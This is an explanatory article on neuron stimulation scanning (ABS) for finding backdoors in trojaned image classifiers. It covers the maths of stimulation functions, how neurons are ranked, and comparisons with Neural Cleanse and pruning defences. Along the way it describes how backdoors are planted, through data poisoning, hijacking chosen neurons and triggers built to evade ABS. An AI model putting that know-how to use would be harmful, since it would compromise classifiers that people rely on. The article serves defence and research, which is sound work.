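# Neuron stimulation scanning for compromised neurons in trojaned image classifiers

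## Trojaned image classifiers and the task of finding a hidden trigger

Neuron stimulation scanning checks whether an image classifier has a hidden backdoor. A classifier with a backdoor, also called a trojaned model, labels ordinary images correctly but outputs a label the attacker chose in advance when an image contains a secret trigger. The person doing the check has the model but has never seen the trigger, so the scan tests the network's internal neurons. It sets one neuron at a time to a range of values and records how the label scores change, on the theory that a backdoor gives some neuron far too much influence over one label. The best-known method of this kind is Artificial Brain Stimulation, which Liu, Lee and colleagues introduced in *ABS* (2019).

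### How a classifier arrives at a label

An image classifier is a long chain of arithmetic. Pixel values go in at one end, and one score per label comes out at the other. The score is the label's logit, and the label with the highest logit is the prediction. (Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, which doesn't change the winner.)

Layers of neurons sit between the network's input and its output. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In the networks discussed here, this function is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 3 and −4, and a bias of 1. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, and the neuron outputs 3.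 If the second input rises to 2, the sum is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. The neuron's output is called its activation, and it becomes an input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions match the labels on a large set of example images.

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, where the word "neuron" is ambiguous. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one activation at each position. The activations from one filter form a channel, or feature map, which shows how strongly the filter responded at each position. A layer with 64 filters and 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 activations but only 64 channels. In their mathematical analysis, Liu and colleagues count every position separately, so a layer has width × height × depth neurons. In practice, "neuron" often means a whole channel, since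 every position in it shares the same weights.

The classifiers in the ABS experiments had between roughly 470,000 and 145 million parameters, with no description of what each one does, and nobody can find a hidden rule by reading through that many values. Running the model on test images shows only how it behaves on those images.

### What a backdoor is and how it gets in

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) made the attack widely known with *BadNets*. They trained a classifier of U.S. street signs that was less than one percentage point less accurate on clean images than a classifier without a backdoor, but that read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. They considered two kinds of victim: those who send data to an outside company and get a trained model back, and those who download a finished model from a public collection and adapt it. Either victim will probably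 measure the model's accuracy on held-out images and reject it if the accuracy is too low. The attacker therefore has to keep that accuracy high, so this usual check does not reveal a good backdoor.

The trigger is whatever the attacker adds to or does to the image (the Post-it note), and the target label is the label the attacker wants the model to output (speed limit). The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. A benign model is one in which nobody has planted a backdoor. A backdoor can leave accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trojaned a classifier of handwritten digits, using a white square covering a small corner of the image as the trigger. The attack success rate was 99.9%, while accuracy on clean digits was 98.54%, compared with 98.88% for a benign version.

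An attacker can trojan a classifier in two main ways. The simpler one is to poison the training data. The attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images, changes their labels to the target label and trains on the mixture. Ordinary training is enough to teach the classifier to link the trigger to the target label, because every poisoned image has both. The proportion of poisoned images varies a lot. Wang and colleagues poisoned 10% to 20% of their training images, while Liu and colleagues poisoned only 1% for some of their models.

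The other route starts from a finished model and needs none of its original training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan et al., 2020) describes how it works. The attacker synthesises stand-in training images from the model, chooses certain internal neurons, and computes a trigger that drives their activations as high as possible. The attacker then retrains the part of the network between those neurons and the output, so that the extreme activations lead to the target label. This method deliberately links the trigger to chosen neurons, whereas with poisoned data, the training process determines where in the network the backdoor ends up. Neuron stimulation is an open question largely because a backdoor from poisoned data may or may not end up anywhere in particular.

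### Kinds of trigger

The classic trigger is a patch, a small pattern that covers part of the image. A perturbation trigger instead shifts pixel values slightly across the picture. The shift may be a fixed faint pattern, or the attacker may first compute a change that would push an image from one class to another even without a trojan, and then train the model to treat that change as the trigger. Liu and colleagues call both patches and perturbations pixel-space triggers, because the attacker can describe them as a pattern of pixels.

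A trigger can also be a photo filter. Liu and colleagues used two from Instagram, Nashville, which yellows a picture and raises its contrast, and Gotham, which makes it black and white with a bluish cast. A filter that raises contrast darkens dark pixels and lightens light ones, so the change to each pixel depends on the picture, and no single pattern added to every image would reproduce it. Such triggers, which a scan must handle separately, are called feature-space triggers because what the filtered images have in common shows up in the features the network computes, not in the pixels.

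The range of triggers has grown since. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also list natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, barely visible warping of the image, and triggers that a second network generates anew for each image. They find that many of the older methods for reconstructing triggers work well on a reusable patch but poorly when the trigger differs from image to image.

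Attacks also differ in which images they work on. Some triggers send an image of any class to the target label. Others work on only one source class, so a sticker might make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign but have no effect on a yield sign. The second kind takes a little more work to plant. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the builders of one large test collection also stamped the trigger on images of other classes and left those labels correct, which forced the network to tie the trigger to the source class. Such triggers are harder for a scanner to find because even the true trigger will usually have no effect on a random clean image. ABS is built for the first kind and assumes one trigger per target label that works on images of every class.

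### What the scanner has to work with

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence community. It produced 19,264 trained models, about half of them trojaned, for teams to test their detectors on. From the start it focused on inspecting finished models. Reese and colleagues give the practical reason that organisations routinely take models from vendors and public repositories, often without being able to see the training data or how the models were trained.

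ABS makes the same assumption. The defender can inspect all of the model's weights and has at least one clean image for each label, which Liu and colleagues note is about as many samples as many published models come with. The defender does not have the trigger, any poisoned images or the training data, and does not know which label the attacker targeted or whether the model was attacked at all. These assumptions have changed little since. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a scanner for adapted versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, also assumes full access to the weights and no access to the trigger, though it uses about 1,000 unlabelled images.

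Trying triggers at random is impractical. A patch of 4 × 4 colour pixels, with 256 levels in each of three colour channels, allows about 10 to the power of 115 patterns, and the patch could be anywhere in the image. Many patterns close to the real trigger would also activate the backdoor, which improves the odds, but not enough to rely on. Scanners therefore search by optimization. They start with some change to the image and repeatedly adjust it to raise the score of a suspected target label. If the search succeeds, it produces a reconstructed trigger, which is better evidence than a verdict alone because the defender can stamp it on new images and check how the model classifies them.

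Benign models have weak spots too. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, computed for that image, that makes a benign model misclassify it. Some patches fool a benign model on many different images, and Gao, Doan and colleagues liken these to a "ghost" backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had picked up only ordinary misclassification. A scanner therefore has to find a change that forces one label and also have some reason to think that an attacker put the weakness there.

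Instead of scanning the model, a defender can check the images it receives once it is in use. In *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the defender blends each incoming image with various others and looks at how the predictions vary. An ordinary photo of a dog stops looking like a dog when blended, so the predictions scatter. If the photo carries a strong trigger, the model keeps predicting the target label, and this consistency reveals the attack. However, the method can't detect anything until the attacker uses the trigger, and the defender has to run extra predictions for every image in the meantime. A scan aims to find out whether the model is trojaned before it is deployed.

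### Searching from the outside

When ABS appeared, the leading scanner was Neural Cleanse, developed by Wang and colleagues. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images of all the other classes to that label. The search jointly adjusts a pattern of colours and a mask that sets how strongly the pattern overwrites each pixel. It keeps the total of the mask values low, balancing this against the patch's success so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images. An ordinary label needs a large patch to overpower what the image really shows. A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target label, so the patch for that label can be about as small as the trigger or smaller. Neural Cleanse compares the patch sizes across all labels and flags any label whose patch is abnormally small relative to the typical spread.

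Neural Cleanse worked on all six trojaned models in its original paper. The most telling of Liu and colleagues' several objections is that its search can converge on the wrong thing. They trojaned a CIFAR-10 classifier (ten classes of small pictures, including airplanes and deer) so that a yellow rectangle meant "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse produced something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a shape that looked like a wing the other 40%. For "deer", it produced what looked like antlers. Wings and antlers do push a classifier towards those labels, so they are valid results if judged only by the classifier's outputs.

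The method also needs many clean images. With only a handful, it can often find a small patch that fools the model on all of them even when there is no backdoor. It also depends on the trigger being small. On a traffic sign model with 32 × 32 pixel images, Wang and colleagues found that a square trigger larger than 14 × 14 pixels no longer stood out from the patches for labels the attacker had not targeted. The limit was higher for a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, where they could still detect triggers covering 39% of the image. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the method failed at considerably smaller sizes. They also saw no strong reason for an attacker to keep the trigger small, since nobody sees it until the attack begins.

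ABS looks inside the model for hints about where to search for a trigger. Wang and colleagues had considered looking for anomalies among the internal activations but decided it was too hard because those activations were so poorly understood. Yet their own results suggested that there was something to find. After reconstructing a trigger, they ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how differently each responded to clean and triggered images. The top 1% were enough to keep the backdoor working when all the others in that layer were set to zero. Neural Cleanse could identify those neurons only after it had found a trigger, whereas ABS looks for suspicious neurons first and uses them to guide the search.

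Neuron stimulation takes its name from electrical brain stimulation, a 19th-century technique in which an experimenter applies currents of various strengths to selected neurons in a human or animal brain and observes the response, such as pleasure or aversion. Stimulating an artificial neuron is easier. The defender runs the model on a clean image, replaces one neuron's activation with a chosen value, and lets the rest of the network compute the logits. The defender doesn't need an image that would produce that activation, which makes the technique useful against a trigger that only the attacker has seen.

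## What makes a neuron compromised

A neuron is compromised if some range of its activations makes the model assign almost any image to the target label, and if the backdoor causes this effect. Stimulation can test the first condition. The test is to set the neuron to a value in that range, keep the rest of its layer at the values the image produced, and check whether the target label's logit is the highest for nearly all images of every class. Liu and colleagues describe the neuron's activation falling in that range as the dominant reason the model predicts the target label.

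The second half of the definition matters because benign neurons can pass the test too. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, so it changes linearly as one neuron's activation grows, and the label with the largest weight on that neuron eventually has the highest logit. Almost every neuron in that layer can therefore force some label at some activation value, but there may be no image that produces that value.

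Liu and colleagues give an example from a trojaned classifier of handwritten digits. Stimulating a benign neuron and a compromised one had similar effects on the logits. When they ran all their images through the model, including the poisoned ones, the benign neuron's activation never rose above 1.8, which was too low to raise the label's score. A poisoned image raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4. So a neuron is compromised only if some range of its activation forces the label and a trigger can move it into that range. The defender can look for the range directly but doesn't have the trigger, so ABS then reconstructs one.

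### Why a backdoor should leave such a neuron

A poisoned dataset usually contains the same picture twice, once untouched with its correct label and once with the trigger and the target label. The two copies differ only in the trigger, so training can separate them only by using it. The trigger also looks the same every time and always comes with the target label. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce errors, should therefore learn it as a strong feature of that label. There is good evidence that this happens. For every combination of network and trigger that Liu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the trigger worked on more than 96% of test images on average.

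The next claim is that one or a few neurons carry this feature. Liu and colleagues call this most likely but don't derive it. It is true by construction if the attacker hijacked chosen neurons, but training on poisoned data doesn't require it, since a network could also fit the data by letting the trigger change 200 neurons slightly. The scan also relies on the stronger one-neuron assumption, that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. This assumption held for all the trojaned models in the ABS experiments, though Liu and colleagues warn that it may fail against more sophisticated attacks.

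If each neuron in a layer is treated as an axis, an image becomes a point whose coordinates are the activations it produces. In a benign model, similar images land near each other and usually get the same label, so the points that the model labels "car" form local regions. A persistent backdoor works on images of every class, whatever else they contain. If its target label is "car", the model has to label both a deer with the trigger and a ship with the trigger as cars, so the region for "car" has to cut across the whole space.

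Liu and colleagues illustrate this by plotting the score for "car" as a surface over the activations of two neurons, α and β. The benign model's surface has a hill, because the score is high only for certain combinations of the two activations. The trojaned model's surface has a sharp ridge at α ≈ 70 that runs the full length of the β axis. A clean image has α = 20 and β = 0, which gives a score of 0.1. Raising α to 70, as the trigger does, increases the score to 1.2, and the model outputs "car".

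Sweeping α upwards from 20 with β held at 0 traces a straight line across the landscape that meets the ridge at α = 70. An image that starts at β = 40 follows a parallel line and also meets the ridge at α = 70. The sweep meets the ridge from every starting point, so the defender can find it without the trigger or a large set of images. By contrast, a sweep of α crosses a hill only if the image's value of β lines up with it.

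On this account, a sweep from a single clean image is enough to expose a compromised neuron. Using one image per label helps rule out benign neurons, since a benign neuron that forces "car" when the sweep starts from a truck may do nothing when it starts from a frog.

The geometry depends on the one-neuron assumption more than it first appears to. If a trigger works on every image, then every triggered image lands in the target region, but the route there need not run along a single axis. Suppose the model outputs "car" only when α is near 70 and β is near 50. A trigger could push both neurons to those values from any starting image, and the backdoor would be perfectly persistent. Sweeping α with β held at 0 would still find nothing. (Attackers can build backdoors like this on purpose.)

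### Forcing the label, responding to the trigger, and being necessary

The phrase "backdoor neuron" can mean three things. A neuron may be sufficient, meaning that stimulating it forces the target label. It may respond strongly, meaning that its activation changes a lot when the trigger is present. Or it may be necessary, meaning that pruning it (fixing its output at zero) stops the backdoor from working. Stimulation tests for sufficiency, while much of the published evidence concerns response or necessity.

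Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced the standard measure of response, trigger-activated change. For channel k it is

TAC(k) = average over images x of ‖F_k(x with trigger) − F_k(x)‖,

where F_k(x) is the channel's feature map and the bars mean Euclidean length. If a channel has four positions and the trigger changes them by 3, 0, −4 and 0, the change for that image is √(9 + 16) = 5. Feature maps with more positions tend to give larger values, so the numbers are hard to compare across image sizes. In a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer network) that they trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch, Zheng and colleagues found that some layers had a few channels with values far above the rest. They note that a defender can't use the measure, because computing it requires the trigger.

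Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) define the quantity slightly differently in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. They subtract the clean activation from the triggered one and keep the sign, so a neuron that the trigger switches off gets a negative value.

A neuron can have some of the three properties without having all of them, as a made-up example shows. Neurons A, B and C feed the logits, and all are at 0 on clean images. The trigger raises A and B to 50 and C to 200. The target label's logit is 0.3 × A + 0.3 × B, and C affects no label. Another label has a logit of 10, which none of the three neurons changes.

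Setting A to 50 on a clean image gives the target label a score of 15, which beats 10, so A is sufficient. The trigger gives the target label 30. If the defender prunes A, a triggered image still gives it 15 and the backdoor still works, so A isn't necessary. B is also sufficient but not necessary. C responds four times as strongly as A or B but doesn't affect the outcome.

If the other label's logit is 20 instead, the trigger still flips the label, because it gives the target label a logit of 30. Setting A to 50, the activation the trigger produces, gives the target label only 15, so A alone no longer forces the label at that activation. Pruning A also leaves the target label with 15 on a triggered image, so A is now necessary. A scan that raised A to 70 would still flip the label, but the trigger never raises A that high.

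Real networks have gaps like these. ABS tried to reconstruct a trigger from each of the top ten candidate neurons in a model, and Liu and colleagues counted a candidate as compromised if its trigger worked nearly as well as the best one. The average count ranged from 2 for their ImageNet models to 8 for a face recogniser, and a trigger reconstructed from any of these neurons worked. This looks like the redundancy of A and B in the first case, where the backdoor still works after one neuron is pruned.

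A neuron can also respond to the trigger without being necessary for the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues used clean images to estimate how much the trigger changes each neuron in the layer just before the logits, then used the estimates to prune at a ratio of 20%. Across six attacks on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 46.0%. The rate fell to 0.3% for one attack but stayed at 87.6% for another. Errors in the estimates may explain some of the remaining attack success. But when they retrained the pruned BadNets model on clean images, its attack success rate rose from 37.7% back to 100%, so the remaining weights evidently held enough of the backdoor to restore it.

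### How prominent backdoor neurons are under ordinary attacks

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence that ordinary attacks leave prominent neurons, in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They measured trigger-activated change across 512 neurons for a range of attacks and found substantially higher values than in benign models. This comparison matters because stamping a pattern on an image changes some activations even in a model with no backdoor.

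They also ran four pruning methods on ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and trojaned with 12 common attacks. Before pruning, every attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

| Pruning method | Neurons it targets | Attacks (of 12) it cut below 10% success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Those that stay inactive on clean images; brief retraining follows | 4 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Those most sensitive to worst-case noise in their weights | 8 |
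| Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | Those whose weights allow an unusually large reaction to a small change in the image | 9 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Those exposed when the model unlearns and then relearns its normal task | 6 |

For 11 of the 12 attacks, at least one method brought the success rate below 7%. In ten of those cases, the most effective method reduced clean accuracy by less than five percentage points. This is good evidence that most of these backdoors depended on a group of neurons that was largely unnecessary for ordinary classification, but it doesn't show whether any single neuron in such a group could force the label alone.

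The exception was Narcissus, which still succeeded 49% of the time after the most effective pruning. One method cut Adap-Blend's success rate to 1.6% but also lowered accuracy by 14 points, and the other three left its success rate above 67%. Both attacks differ from the training setup in the argument above. Narcissus poisons images without changing their labels, and Adap-Blend includes some triggered images with their correct labels, which weakens the link between trigger and target. These differences can't fully explain the results, because another attack that leaves labels unchanged fell to a 0.4% success rate.

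The results were also weaker on larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Xu and colleagues found that Channel Lipschitzness Pruning left six of eight common attacks with success rates above 60%. The backdoor neurons may be less prominent there, or the method may prune the wrong ones.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, compared ten attacks and reported trigger-activated change in the last convolutional layer. On ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, with the attacks at their higher poisoning rates, the nine attacks that rely on training scored between 2.1 and 10.7, while the tenth, DFBA, scored 413. In DFBA the attacker edits the weights directly and routes the backdoor through one neuron per layer, so it is nearly the purest possible case of a compromised neuron. The contrast depends on the architecture. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, DFBA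 scored 5.67 and Narcissus scored 1.39. The study gives no raw benign values for this measure, so we can't tell from it whether a score of 3 is abnormal.

Tajalli and colleagues also computed the quantity that Channel Lipschitzness Pruning uses, an upper bound on how strongly a channel can react to a change in the image. The highest value in the benign ResNet18 was 6.09. It was only slightly higher, at 6.3 to 6.6, for BadNets, Blend (which mixes a faint picture into the whole image) and WaNet (which warps the image slightly), three of the best-known attacks, again at the higher poisoning rate. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, reached 9.4, and DFBA reached 17.8.

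They treat this bound as an estimate of a channel's influence on the output, and point out that a channel can respond to the trigger while hardly affecting the prediction. The distinction is right, but the bound is a poor test of it because Zheng and colleagues defined it to cover the path from the image to the channel, not the path from the channel to the label. Neuron stimulation measures that second path directly.

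## Measuring what one neuron can do to the output

Stimulating one neuron over a range of activation values x produces a curve for each label that shows how the label's logit depends on x. Liu and colleagues call this curve the neuron stimulation function, Z_i(x), where i is the label.

Each function belongs to one neuron, one label and one image. The image determines the activations of the other neurons in the layer, which affect the shape of the function's curve. With ten labels and one image per label, a neuron has 100 curves, and a layer of 64 channels has 6,400. When the neuron's activation is the one the image normally produces, the curve equals the model's ordinary logit for that label.

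### How each layer bends the curve

Suppose the defender stimulates neuron α, and the only other neuron in its layer is β, whose activation stays at v_β. A neuron γ in the next layer then outputs

f_γ(x) = relu(w(α,γ) · x + w(β,γ) · v_β + b_γ),

where w(α,γ) is the weight from α to γ and b_γ is γ's bias. Everything except x is a constant, so the expression inside the brackets is a straight line in x, which the ReLU cuts off at zero. If w(α,γ) is positive, γ outputs zero until x reaches

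x₁ = −(w(β,γ) · v_β + b_γ) / w(α,γ)

and then rises in a straight line. Liu and colleagues call x₁ a turn point. If the weight is negative, γ is active below the turn point and outputs zero above it. If the weight is zero, α has no effect on γ.

Each neuron in this layer can have its own turn point, and these points divide the x-axis into intervals. Within an interval, each neuron's output is a straight line. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these lines, which is also a straight line, and applies its ReLU. If the line crosses zero inside the interval, the ReLU adds a turn point there and splits the interval in two. This repeats at each later layer until the logits, which are weighted sums with no ReLU. Each Z_i(x) is therefore continuous and piecewise linear, meaning it consists of straight segments joined end to end.

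Other common layers preserve this form. A convolution is a weighted sum, as is average pooling, which replaces a small window of activations with their mean. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each window, so it isn't a convolution with constant weights, although Liu and colleagues treat all pooling that way. It can add turn points too, wherever a different position becomes the largest. A ResNet also adds the outputs of two layers, and the sum of two piecewise linear functions is piecewise linear.

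The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Conversely, for any such function, there is a ReLU network that computes it. Piecewise linearity alone therefore puts no limit on how narrow a peak can be, so a defender who looks for peaks by sampling can miss them.

### A worked example

In a made-up network, neurons α and β feed two neurons, γ and θ. Both γ and θ give α a weight of 1 and β a weight of −1. The bias is −2 for γ and −6 for θ. An image of an airplane sets α to 2 and β to 2. With β held at 2 and α's activation written as x, this gives

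γ = relu(x − 4) and θ = relu(x − 8).

The model has two labels, A for airplane and C for car, with logits

Z_A = 5 − γ and Z_C = 3γ − 6θ.

| x | γ | θ | Z_A | Z_C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the image's own value) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | A |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | C |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 12 | C |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | −3 | 0 | C |
| 14 | 10 | 6 | −5 | −6 | A |

Between x = 4 and x = 8, only γ is active, so the car logit rises by 3 for each unit of x. Above 8, θ is also active and contributes −6 per unit, so the logit falls by 3 per unit. The logit therefore peaks at 12 when x = 8, even though neither γ nor θ ever decreases as x increases.

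Setting the two logits equal gives the exact range in which C wins. On the rising side, 3(x − 4) = 5 − (x − 4) gives x = 5.25. On the falling side, 36 − 3x = 9 − x gives x = 13.5. Stimulating α to any value between these two makes the model classify the airplane as a car.

### Why an exact answer takes too long

Liu and colleagues implemented an exact algorithm that finds the turn points layer by layer, as described above. Its weakness is that the number of turn points can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer has N neurons, the first layer after α can create about N turn points, and so about N intervals. In the next layer, each of the N neurons can add a turn point in every interval, giving about N² turn points. After k layers there may be about N^k, so the worst-case computation grows at most in proportion to N^k, written O(N^k).

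The number of straight pieces in a network's output can grow exponentially with depth. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with one input and four neurons per layer whose output has 4^L straight pieces after L layers. With ten layers, or 40 neurons, the output has 1,048,576 pieces.

That network needs carefully chosen weights, and ordinary networks are much simpler. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the space of possible images grows in proportion to the number of neurons. In their experiments on handwritten digits, there was about one piece per neuron at the start, and the number stayed within a small multiple of that throughout training. For three layers of 64 neurons, one piece per neuron means 192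 pieces, while N^k is 262,144. These results are only a guide to how many pieces a scanner will encounter, because they describe changes to the input image, whereas stimulation changes an activation inside the network and may push it far outside its usual range.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a tool that computes a network's output exactly along a line between two inputs. The same calculation applies to stimulation, because changing one activation also moves along a straight line, in the space of a layer's activations. The paper's worst-case bound has the same form as the one for ABS. In practice, most of the ReLUs stayed either on or off along the whole line and so added no turn points. Even so, a line from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image averaged between about 2,600 and 14,000 linear pieces, depending on the network.

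Their tool often finished one line within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but took over an hour on large ImageNet networks because of very large max-pooling layers. A scan needs a line for every combination of neuron and image, so at one second each, 10,000 neurons and ten images would take almost 28 hours. Liu and colleagues found that real models had far fewer turn points than the worst case, yet their exact program still took hours to scan a complex model such as a ResNet. They decided this was too slow for a practical scanner, so they sampled the functions instead.

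### Choosing where to sample

To take a sample, ABS sets the activation of neuron α to one value and runs only the layers after it. Sampling is much simpler than tracking turn points, but it gives no direct information about the activation values between samples.

Sotoudeh and Thakur show that sampling can miss changes in the output of a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They varied the distance to an approaching plane and sampled the network's advice. In one stretch every sample was "weak left", but the exact calculation found a region of "strong left" inside it. Sampling a neuron stimulation function can miss a narrow peak in the same way.

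ABS needs a range of activations to test. A ReLU neuron's activation can't go below zero, but it has no fixed upper limit. Beyond a last turn point, however, every label's function is a straight line. ABS starts from the activation the image produced and samples in both directions. Going up, it samples until the slopes for all labels have stayed constant over several samples, then takes exponentially larger steps to confirm that they remain constant, and stops. Going down, it checks a set number of evenly spaced samples between the starting activation and zero.

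In the worked example, suppose ABS moves up from 2 in steps of 4. The samples at 10, 14, 18 and 22 show a constant slope of −3 for C and −1 for A. ABS could then jump to 30, 46 and 78, find the same slopes, and stop. The rule can fail because another turn point may follow a long straight stretch, and the larger steps could skip a narrow peak.

If the last segment slopes upwards, the logit has no maximum. In the layer just before the logits, this happens for every label to which the neuron has a positive weight. If the weight is 0.3 and the activation starts at 0, raising the activation to 50 adds 15 to the logit, and raising it to 100 adds 30. The activation at which ABS stops can therefore change how suspicious such a neuron looks. Liu and colleagues leave out the formal definition of their sampling algorithm, and their description doesn't give a common cut-off for these cases.

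ABS adjusts the spacing of its samples as it goes, because small steps are slow and large steps may miss a peak. Whenever three neighbouring samples of any label's function do not lie on a straight line, it takes more samples between them. It ignores small differences in slope to save time.

The worked example shows why this isn't always enough. Samples of Z_C at 0, 4 and 12 all equal 0. Because they lie on a straight line, ABS wouldn't look closer and would miss the peak at 8. ABS therefore samples different labels at different points. Samples of Z_A at 2, 6 and 14 equal 5, 3 and −5. The slope is −0.5 between the first two and −1 between the last two, so ABS samples more closely in this region. If it tries x = 10, it finds that Z_C is 6. Since Z_C is 0 at both 4 and 12, this value prompts further sampling, which leads to the peak.

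Misaligned sampling works here because the two labels share a turn point. When γ becomes active at 4, it bends both curves, so a bend in the airplane logit suggests that the car logit may bend nearby. Labels in a real network usually depend on many of the same neurons, but a sharp peak for one label may not produce a visible bend in another label's curve.

Each run computes all the logits, so the defender can also check the other classes' logits without extra runs. The run at x = 6 that gives Z_A = 3 also gives Z_C = 6, and checking that value would reveal the peak.

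Other implementations may take far fewer samples. The documentation for trojanvision's *model_inspection* describes a separate version of ABS that takes five by default. With so few, a narrow peak could easily fall between them unless the program adds samples where the curve bends.

### Stimulating a whole channel

In a convolutional layer, the defender also has to decide which positions in a channel to change. In *AGNES*, Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023) examined the ABS source code and found that it sets every position in a channel to the same value. They argue that this stimulation can be too strong, because a real image would never make all the positions so active at once.

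Suppose a channel has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, all at zero on a clean image, and the next step averages them. A patch trigger that raises 61 of them (about 6%) to 70 gives an average of about 4. Stimulating the whole channel to 70 gives an average of 70, so the test measures the effect of an input about 17 times stronger than the trigger's.

Dhonthi and colleagues instead group the positions in a layer by how active they are on clean images, and stimulate only the position closest to the centre of each group. They expect the positions a trigger activates to have similar, low values on clean images and so to end up in the same group. They found this pattern when comparing clean and triggered images in a trojaned model. Their method makes the stimulation less extreme, but it could miss a backdoor that needs many positions in the channel to be active together.

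### From curves to a ranking

Once ABS has the sampled functions, it needs to rank the neurons. It starts with the elevation, which is how far stimulation can raise a label's logit above its ordinary value on an image:

elevation = highest sampled value of Z_i(x) − Z_i at the image's own activation.

In the worked example, the elevation for C is 12 − 0 = 12. For A it is 0, because the airplane logit is already at its maximum of 5 when α has its original value.

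ABS computes this for every image and takes the lowest elevation as the neuron's score for that label. If a neuron can raise "car" by 14 on a ship, 13 on a deer and 2 on a frog, its score for "car" is 2. Taking the lowest value favours neurons whose effect persists across images. Liu and colleagues show a benign neuron that raises a label's logit substantially on one image but only slightly on another, so it would get a low score. ABS leaves out images that already belong to the label, because making a car look more like a car isn't evidence of a backdoor.

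The last step is to subtract the neuron's second-highest label score from its highest. Liu and colleagues chose this gap over the highest score alone because some benign neurons raise several labels. In one CIFAR-10 model, a benign neuron and a compromised neuron both raised the same label, but the benign one raised another label by a similar amount. They interpret the benign neuron as representing a feature that the two labels share. A compromised neuron should mainly raise the target label.

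The made-up scores below show the difference. Each label's score is already the lowest elevation across the images.

| Neuron | Airplane | Car | Ship | Deer | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, responds to blue backgrounds | 20 | 3 | 18 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Compromised, target label "car" | 2 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Benign, responds to antlers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The blue-background neuron ranks first by highest score but last by gap, because blue sky and sea help the classifier recognise both airplanes and ships. The antler neuron still has a fairly large gap, since antlers are evidence for only one label. Ranking by gap therefore removes shared features from the top of the list, but not features that belong to a single class.

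### Why ABS keeps ten neurons

A high score isn't proof of a backdoor, so ABS tries to reconstruct a trigger from each of the ten neurons with the largest gaps. Keeping several is sensible because including a benign neuron only adds some computing time, while leaving out a compromised one means it gets no further test. Dhonthi and colleagues note that the list usually contains many false positives.

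Checking more candidate neurons lowers the chance of missing a compromised one but takes longer. Liu and colleagues needed 80 seconds to reconstruct triggers from ten candidates on a small CIFAR-10 model and 1,000 seconds on a 110-layer ResNet. Ten candidates were enough for their ordinary attacks, but they had to examine the top 40 when they trained backdoors specifically to evade ABS. The trojanvision version keeps 20 by default.

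### What the score can get wrong

The elevation measures how much stimulating a neuron raises a label's logit, which may not be enough to change the prediction. If stimulation raises the "frog" logit from −20 to 0 while the "truck" logit stays at 10, the elevation is 20 but the classifier still predicts "truck". A neuron like this could be listed without being able to force any label.

The ranking also doesn't require the peaks to occur at the same activation. In the worked example, an image that sets β to 12 instead of 2 raises both turn points by 10, so C wins between 15.25 and 23.5 instead of between 5.25 and 13.5. The elevation is 12 for both images if α starts below the turn points, but no single value of α makes the output "car" for both. Liu and colleagues describe a compromised neuron as one that works within a specific range, but their published procedure finds the maximum separately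 for each image. Dhonthi and colleagues state the stricter condition that the same stimulation value should give the same output whatever the image's class.

Because the score is the lowest elevation, a single unusual image can reduce it sharply. Suppose a compromised neuron can raise the car logit to 12 on any image, and most images start with a car logit near 0. If one picture of a truck already has a car logit of 9, the elevation on that image is only 3, and so is the neuron's score. The neuron may therefore drop in the ranking even if it can force the label.

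The choice of images therefore matters, even though one per label is enough in principle. Liu supplies ten CIFAR-10 images with the ABS code and says in the notes that using 50 can make the results more stable. Extra images can't raise a neuron's lowest elevation, but they give benign neurons more chances to fail.

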